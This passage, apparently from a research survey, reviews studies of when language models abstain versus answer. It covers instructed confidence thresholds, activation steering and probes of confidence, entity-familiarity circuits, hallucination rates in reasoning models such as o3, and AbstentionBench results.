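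Scores also can't show whether a model adjusts its abstention to the threshold. Under the open rubric at t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below a policy of always abstaining. But they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when told never to abstain, so both lack of knowledge and poor decisions about when to abstain could have lowered their scores. OLMo 2 32B abstained at similar rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (40%, 36% and 37%), yet it scored 0.33 points per question above always abstaining because its usual rate happened to suit a threshold of 0.75.

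### Giving the model its probability of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it lacks an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". Moon then gave it the open rubric and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9.

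Moon measured how much raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced the chance of answering when the stated probability was between 60% and 85%, where the two thresholds require different decisions. He then subtracted the reduction at 20%, 40% and 95%, where both require the same decision. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one whose decisions don't depend on the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model whose chance of answering rises gradually with the stated probability can score well below 1 even if its cutoffs are right, but most of the cutoffs, the probabilities at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain, were wrong too. The released OLMo 3's cutoff rose only from 55% to 68% when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, and Tulu 3's fell.

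OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so a failure to apply the threshold is a plausible explanation. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the test did not fully replace the model's estimate with a known one.

The models responded more strongly when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues had likewise found that models handled a pure gamble better than the same decision about an exam answer. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present, though on only 20 questions. But their abstention rates barely changed with the threshold, so their ability to use a supplied probability did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

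### What counts as an abstention

It is harder to establish whether the models use their own confidence well. Moon counted each checkpoint's abstentions, then withheld the same number of answers, choosing those with the lowest P(True), and compared how many right answers each method withheld. On average, the checkpoints' own decisions withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions. But the models sometimes gave different answers under different prompts. The gap fell to about 1 when Moon used only questions whose answers stayed the same, and rose to about 15 when he scored the answers the models actually gave.

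The result also depended on the grader. The main grader, a language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no answer. A simpler program looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. Under the open rubric at t = 0.75, both graders counted the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the main grader alone counted another 7.7%. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was one that only the main grader counted.

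The phrase-matching program therefore found almost no abstentions in those models, and only four checkpoints had enough abstentions for the comparison with P(True). On those four, the gap was about 10 right answers per 100 abstentions with the main grader and 30 with the program, which also graded right answers differently. In an audit of 240 randomly chosen replies, the main grader matched the final labels, which were adjudicated by humans, 97.1% of the time, and the program matched them 83.8% of the time. The main grader is therefore more credible, but Moon treats the comparison with P(True) as too fragile to support a conclusion about how the models decide.

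Incomplete replies can cause similar problems. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of models that process images, treats badly formatted replies and replies that reach the length limit without an answer as abstentions, along with explicit ones. In Moon's experiment, an early version of SmolLM3 hit the length limit in 99% of its replies at t = 0.75. It scored higher than it would have by always abstaining because the grader counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions.

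The meaning of a reply can also change with the prompt. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when a user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41 points on questions with neutral evidence. The study counted replies that the model couldn't confirm the claim as abstentions, so the increase may partly reflect the request for confirmation. Moon recommends stating how an evaluation codes abstentions and checking important comparisons with a second validated method.

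### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow the threshold, a separate program can apply it. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, measured P(True) for each answer, and used labeled examples to convert P(True) into an estimated chance of being right. Moon fitted the conversion on four-fifths of the questions at a time and applied it to the rest, so that no question's own label affected its estimate. The program released an answer only if this estimate exceeded t, so coverage can't rise as t increases.

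The table compares results for this method and for the open rubric plus the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Gains are in points per question relative to always abstaining, on the scale where an abstention earns t.

| t | Coverage: line | Coverage: external | Accuracy of answers: line | Accuracy of answers: external | Gain: line | Gain: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
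| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold did better for every checkpoint. It released more than six times as many answers, and they were accurate enough to be worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 neither method gained much. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) had no clear advantage in choosing which ones to release, so most of the gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

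Those results used labels from the same kinds of questions as the test. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program released 29% of the answers and scored 0.066 points per question less than always abstaining would have, which implies that only about half of the released answers were right. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program withheld too many answers but still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. The conversion preserves the order of P(True), so moving it between datasets changes the cutoff but not the ranking of the answers.

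*SCOPE* (2026) found the same asymmetry in a system that uses a language model to judge which of two replies is better and abstains when unsure. With a target error rate of 10%, a cutoff set on an easier benchmark allowed error rates of up to 20% on harder ones, while a cutoff set on a harder benchmark gave rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on easier ones. Transfer to or from PopQA may be especially difficult. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), learned corrections to confidence scores transferred less well when PopQA was involved than between TriviaQA and the science set SciQ, probably because PopQA's subjects are obscure.

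*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. With cutoffs transferred from another question set, NQ Open, the method released no answers on TriviaQA. But it also released none when the researchers set the cutoff using TriviaQA labels alone, so the transfer can't be the whole explanation.

An external threshold therefore requires labeled questions similar to those the system will receive, plus an extra query for each answer. In a separate test on the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the method scored worse than always abstaining when it had 100 labeled questions and better when it had 200.

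### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the training examples taught the model to answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. The fine-tuned model answered 31% of the test questions at t = 0.5 and 1% at t = 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training. But it answered only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered the most. One possible reason is that only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at t = 0.9, so half of the threshold examples taught the model to abstain almost every time.

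A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions reversed on only 0.1% of the questions. It also scored higher than always abstaining would at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, because at unseen thresholds its decisions matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighboring one. That test measures how precisely the model learned its training rule, which is a stricter standard than whether it becomes more cautious as t rises.

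However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question almost eliminated abstention in both versions. At t = 0.75, coverage rose from 1% to 93–94% in three training runs of the first version, and from about 5% to 93% in the second. The original OLMo 3 had the same weakness (its coverage rose from 38% to 97%), and fine-tuning did not remove it. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, similarly found that most models hallucinated more when told to be concise.

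Such training may still work, despite the poor results at unseen thresholds. When Moon used the first training method on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score at t = 0.75 rose from 0.054 points below the score for always abstaining to 0.088 points above it, although this was a single run on 500 questions.

### How far the results extend

The evidence covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters and short factual questions. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. For a rough comparison, Moon tested the four released checkpoints on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75. This suggests that the difference between the two results comes more from the models than from the choice of questions. The 12 checkpoints also offer limited variety because they come from only four models,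 two of which had nearly the same post-training.

Most of the experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When Moon sampled replies instead, the four released models still scored lower at t = 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. He varied the threshold mainly within one wording of the prompt, so another wording might make the models respond more strongly to the threshold.

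Moon recommends that evaluations with stated scoring rules report three things together: how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and how the questions it answers compare with those a confidence signal would select at the same coverage.

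## Interventions inside models that change confidence and abstention

Changing a prompt can change how often a model abstains without showing whether the model's confidence played any part. Kumaran and colleagues used four phases to test whether confidence affects abstention. They measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, used that measurement to predict when it would abstain, altered one model's internal state, and finally told the models what threshold to apply. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all answering without a chain of reasoning. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their results describe models that abstain fairly readily.

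### Confidence with and without the option to abstain

The researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. A language model wrote three wrong options for each question, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who won a computing award, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate".

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options on each of 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its confidence was the probability it gave the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions. In the second phase, when it could abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the same questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

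Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts these abstentions from first-phase confidence:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

Here C is confidence and T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The third quantity, τ, describes how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. At 57% confidence, GPT-4o would therefore still answer 27% of the time, and at 97% it would still abstain 27% of the time. (The paper's coefficients give 77% for the regression with every predictor included but 56% for confidence alone, so the estimate is shakier than it looks.)

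Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how closely Wikipedia search results matched it. The standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of any of these. Even so, confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained | Right, of questions answered | Implicit threshold |
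|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the response counts (the paper gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen). All four models were more accurate on the questions they did not abstain on, but only by 2 to 9 points.

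### Activation steering

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. Activation steering tests for a causal link by changing the model's hidden state as it runs. The hidden state at each token is a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds its output to those numbers. Researchers record the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts, average them within each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. Adding this direction to the hidden state on a new prompt pushes the model toward the first set, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the second.

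Steering requires access to the network, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. For each question they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They derived a steering direction by contrasting 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets did not differ in accuracy. They scaled the direction to 3% of the hidden state's size and multiplied it by up to 2. They then added or subtracted it at the last token before the answer on 500 new questions.

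Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering could have done this by moving probability from abstaining to the answer options, or by changing how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each route, attributed about 67% to the first and 26% to the second.

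The 67% is hard to interpret, however. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining had a higher probability than every answer. The mediation analysis measured confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as measuring the decision to answer or abstain. The steering direction came from the same margin. The experiment is strong evidence that Gemma has an internal direction that controls whether it answers, but weaker evidence that this direction represents its chance of being right.

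As steering raised coverage from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Every question received the same steering, so it worked much like moving a cutoff along a nearly flat risk-coverage curve.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the model was instructed to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to answer only if that probability was above a stated threshold. Otherwise it was to choose a fifth option, which meant getting help from a better-informed model. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and first-phase confidence had about equal effects on whether it abstained.

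The fitted rule for GPT-4o makes it indifferent between answering and abstaining when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, it was indifferent at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. The rule also implies that below 54% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not even at a threshold of zero. At 80% confidence, the indifference points of the other models were about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was closest to the instruction on average, but its transition from answering to abstaining was the most gradual of the four, so many of its individual decisions still fell on the wrong side.

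Gemma's response to the threshold depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can follow a threshold when given a favorable prompt, not that it usually does. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never responded to stated penalties, and Moon found that small open models almost never responded to stated thresholds.

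### Stated confidence as a second predictor

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded each model's stated confidence in its first-phase answers. The table compares this stated confidence with token-probability confidence on the 1,000 test questions.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, token probability | AUROC for correctness, stated | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
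| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it predicted abstention about as well as token probability did. For GPT-4o, regressions that also included the other predictors had a pseudo-R² of 0.153 with token-probability confidence, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both. In all four models, adding either measure to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction. Recalibrating stated confidence on separate questions did not remove its contribution.

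A signal that predicts abstention well but correctness poorly may reflect what the model is disposed to do with an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this idea with a different procedure. The model first answered and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In a later prompt, it saw its answer and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight model configurations and four question sets, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token-probability confidence, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

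Stated confidence may predict abstention better than it predicts correctness simply because it is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a cutoff. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, or about chance. This is evidence against the noisy-estimate explanation, provided that token probability captures most of the information about correctness in the model's confidence. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, whose token probabilities are often close to 1 by the time they write the answer.

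The confidence rating and the later decision also use similar prompts, since both show the model its own answer and ask for a judgment on it. This similarity could explain some of their agreement, but it can't explain the earlier result, because in the second phase of the original experiment the models saw only the question and the options.

### What the hidden state adds

If the two measures each partly reflect one internal state, the hidden state should predict both of them, and it should predict abstention better than either measure does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They recorded the hidden state just before the answer in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain.

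The probes explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token-probability confidence. When the hidden state was already used to predict one measure, adding the other measure barely improved the prediction. Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither measure, so the signal depends on the options as well as the topic.

The hidden state also held information about later abstentions that neither token-probability nor stated confidence captured. Those two measures together predicted second-phase abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers controlled for both, the remaining hidden-state signal predicted it with an AUROC of 0.77, which fell to 0.75 when they also controlled for the full distribution of probabilities over the four options.

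This additional information doesn't seem to be about whether the answer is right. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below token-probability confidence, and the part of its signal that the two confidence measures missed did not help predict abstention. Kumaran found a larger contrast in Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model gave its answer, and before any prompt mentioned abstaining, probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles.

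Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so Kumaran also steered Gemma 4. He built one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering toward low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the corresponding direction for token probability alone also changed how often it abstained. Both directions came from hidden states that occurred before the model was given the option to abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the Gemma 3 experiment.

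### Why the abstentions avoided so few errors

GPT-4o withheld more than half its answers, yet the rest were only 69.1% accurate, up from 63.7% without abstention. Accuracy should have risen much more if GPT-4o's abstentions depended on its confidence and its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers.

On the test questions, where GPT-4o decided whether to answer, the AUROC was 0.75. The gap looks larger next to the AUROC of 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues report in their main text, which accompanies calibration results from a separate set of questions. If the confidences of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, and the least confident 56.6% of answers were withheld, about 94% of the remaining answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.90, and about 82% with an AUROC of 0.75. The lower AUROC therefore accounts for roughly half the apparent shortfall, but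 69.1% is still about 13 points below what a simple cutoff on GPT-4o's token probabilities should achieve.

GPT-4o withheld about 63% of its wrong answers but also about 53% of its right ones. These shares are approximate because they assume that its answers stayed the same between phases, and its preferred answer changed on 18% of questions. Treating its decisions to answer or abstain as a two-level confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.55, the same as for its stated confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave was below its implicit threshold of 77%. With calibrated confidence and a sharp cutoff at 77%, at least 77% of those answers would have been right, but GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, so it gave many answers with confidence below the threshold.

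A model can therefore abstain poorly even when its confidence affects whether it abstains. Token probability's influence on the decision helps to avoid errors, but the influence of stated confidence, or of something else in the hidden state, mostly doesn't. GPT-4o's token probabilities thus reveal more about which answers are wrong than its abstentions suggest.

The prompt may partly explain why GPT-4o's implicit threshold was as high as 77%. It included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct option. In Kumaran's later two-step task, removing a similar warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72.2% to 34.6%. The 77% threshold therefore applies to GPT-4o with this prompt, and would probably have been much lower with a neutral one.

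A stricter cutoff should make the remaining answers more accurate, so extra caution alone can't explain why accuracy rose so little. The warning may also have changed what the model was judging. A model instructed to look for a "clearly correct answer" might abstain because it assigns a low probability to the list containing one, even if it rates its chosen option far more probable than the others. In the award question, for example, the paper prints the right option as "Michael Sugeno", but the winner was Michio Sugeno, so a model that had learned the correct name could have rejected every option for that reason.

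The models in the two-step task remained selective without the warning, abstaining more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers could measure how much the warning weakened selectivity by repeating the second phase with a neutral prompt and comparing accuracy at equal coverage.

### Familiar names and the default "can't answer" response

A model asked an open question about a person may abstain because it doesn't recognize the name, whereas a multiple-choice test always gives it candidate answers to weigh. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal features that respond to known and unknown entities and used them to steer a chat model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent an answer.

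In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method described in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable approximation and traces how features in one layer influence those in later layers. They then tested the resulting diagrams by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so Claude declines by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and Claude replies "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer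 features on the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport.

Some hallucinations may arise when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. In this case, the decision to answer depended on how familiar Karpathy was to the model rather than on the probability that the named paper was right. A model could therefore have well-calibrated token probabilities for each possible title and still answer when all of them are low.

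The account is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. The case studies also cover only a few prompts, so they don't show how often familiarity causes hallucinations.

Anthropic's results support the 2024 work on entity features, and two studies from 2026 examine related mechanisms without repeating the circuit analysis. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One direction in the hidden state separated fake entities from real ones perfectly, but it pushed the model toward making up an answer instead of declining. A much larger part of the hidden state prepared the model to repeat the name. Detecting an unfamiliar entity is therefore not always enough to make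 a model abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favored answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

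To find the source of these errors, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and looked for gates that stayed open or closed under pressure to do the opposite. A median of 5% of components influenced the decision to answer or abstain. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse a decision to answer.

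This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where abstaining is the default and recognizing a name suppresses it. Both the models and the questions differ. A missing document or a question with no agreed answer is a different problem from an unfamiliar name, so the default Anthropic found may be specific to Claude or to questions about named people.

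## Hallucination and abstention in released reasoning models

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same reward of zero, so it should encourage guessing. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, reported results that seemed to show this effect (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is a report on safety tests that a developer releases with a model. The results led to many headlines about newer models hallucinating more than older ones.

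### More answers from o3, right and wrong

The card reports accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA and PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, for each model and for o1, an earlier reasoning model. It doesn't specify the denominator of the hallucination rate. However, in the SimpleQA results for o4-mini that OpenAI later discussed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%. If the card uses the same convention for both tests, the share of questions each model declined is 100% minus its accuracy and hallucination rate.

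| Test and model | Right | Wrong | No answer (derived) | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

According to OpenAI, o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and therefore gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. This fits the PersonQA results, in which o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per 100 questions. A smaller share of o3's answers were right, but that would happen even if o3 had the same knowledge as o1 and used a lower confidence cutoff, because the additional answers would be the ones it was least sure of.

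Whether o1 or o3 did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, o3 scores well above o1, but if each error loses a full point, o1 scores 31 per 100 questions and o3 scores 26. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

The gap between o1 and o3 is much smaller on SimpleQA, and OpenAI calls it minor. When OpenAI listed o3 again in August 2025, its SimpleQA error rate was 46% instead of 51%, so a change of model version or test conditions moved the result by 5 points, compared with the original gap of 7. The PersonQA gap is too large to dismiss in this way, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of that test, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. o1 was also trained with reinforcement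 learning, so comparing it with o3 can't show what such training does to a model that has had none.

### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, including DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other four reasoning models were smaller Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1, meaning fine-tuned on reasoning that R1 wrote, and each was compared with the model it was built from. Li and Ng found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three tests.

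None of the three tests measures abstention separately. TruthfulQA and HalluQA have a language model judge whether each reply is truthful. HaluEval gives the tested model a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct, so the hallucination rate is the share of wrong choices. Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. This sample excludes questions that only R1 got right, so it doesn't show how often reasoning corrected V3's errors.

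Li and Ng's theoretical explanation assumes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is right 1% of the time gets no signal from 99 attempts in 100, and the standard deviation of its training signal is about ten times the mean, whereas at 50% accuracy the two are equal. Li and Ng argue that this variability at low accuracy makes training unstable, that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, and that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. These are plausible reasons for hallucinations to persist or spread during training, but they can't be tested by comparing finished models.

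Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They grouped 12 reasoning models by training method and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Four models had the full pipeline of supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning, three had only reinforcement learning, and five had only fine-tuning. The table shows two models of each kind.

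| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full pipeline | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full pipeline | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
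| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuning only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four full-pipeline models were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. The other eight models had lower average accuracy across the two tests than their counterparts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline generally reduces hallucination and that partial pipelines increase it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination because abstentions and wrong answers lower it equally. Judged by accuracy, o3 hallucinates less than o1 on PersonQA, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 could likewise have gained accuracy by guessing on questions that V3 declined, in which case both papers would be right about the same pair of models. Yao and colleagues' figures don't separate errors from abstentions, so they can't show whether this happened.

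The measure can also count a failure to answer as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone repeated a line of television dialogue until it ran out of space, without ever answering. They found repeated flawed reasoning of this kind in 18% of that model's failures on SimpleQA, compared with 6% of a full-pipeline model's. Another study might have classed some of these replies as abstentions.

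Yao and colleagues also measured calibration by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in the full-pipeline model they tested and rose in the three partially trained ones. The largest rise was in Qwen3-14B, from 0.110 to 0.183. These results are better evidence for their conclusion than the accuracy figures, though they cover only four models.

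They also argue that partial training removes information about uncertainty from the hidden state, but the evidence for this is weak. They trained classifiers to predict from the hidden state whether an answer would be right. Nine of the ten classifier accuracies they report are identical, to the decimal, to the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA. A classifier that predicted "right" every time would score nearly the same, so these figures may not be evidence about uncertainty at all.

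The groups also differed in ways other than the type of pipeline. Yao and colleagues mostly compared the full-pipeline models with instruction-tuned models and the others with base models. Qwen3-32B's counterpart was the same network with reasoning turned off. They acknowledge that because they did not train the models themselves, they could not control the training data, length or settings.

Some later summaries omit the disagreement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites both papers as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, which leaves out Yao and colleagues' result for full pipelines. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) more accurately treats the question as unsettled for models with complete post-training.

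### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions that nobody could answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. They made some of the questions by deleting everything but the final question from problems in GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. They define abstention broadly, so a caveat or a partial answer can count.

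Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did no better on average, even when Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models did worse than the instruction-tuned models they came from, with abstention down 24% on average. Abstention also fell in math and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions.

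The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models: Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5 32B and s1.1. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, and neither had its own stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The figure is therefore evidence about fine-tuning on reasoning examples, although people often cite it as evidence about reinforcement learning.

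In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization mostly raised abstention recall, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program can check, then lowered it. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the drop.

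The reasoning models often expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final replies, which still gave a definite answer. In some cases the model invented information missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy but did not change how often it abstained on one set of math problems and made it abstain less on another. The distilled Llama showed the same trend, while results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

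A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both reasoning and standard models, with no significant increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness. Still, the improvement suggests that the failure comes partly from how the models interpret the task, since a model that could not recognize a missing detail would gain little from being told to look for one.

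A model that is well calibrated on answerable questions can still try to answer unanswerable ones, which is a different mistake from guessing at an unknown fact. Training on math problems that always have solutions could teach a model to fill in missing details without affecting its calibration on answerable questions. A drop in AbstentionBench recall is therefore not direct evidence that a model has become overconfident about facts, and a higher error rate on PersonQA isn't evidence that it has become worse at spotting missing information.

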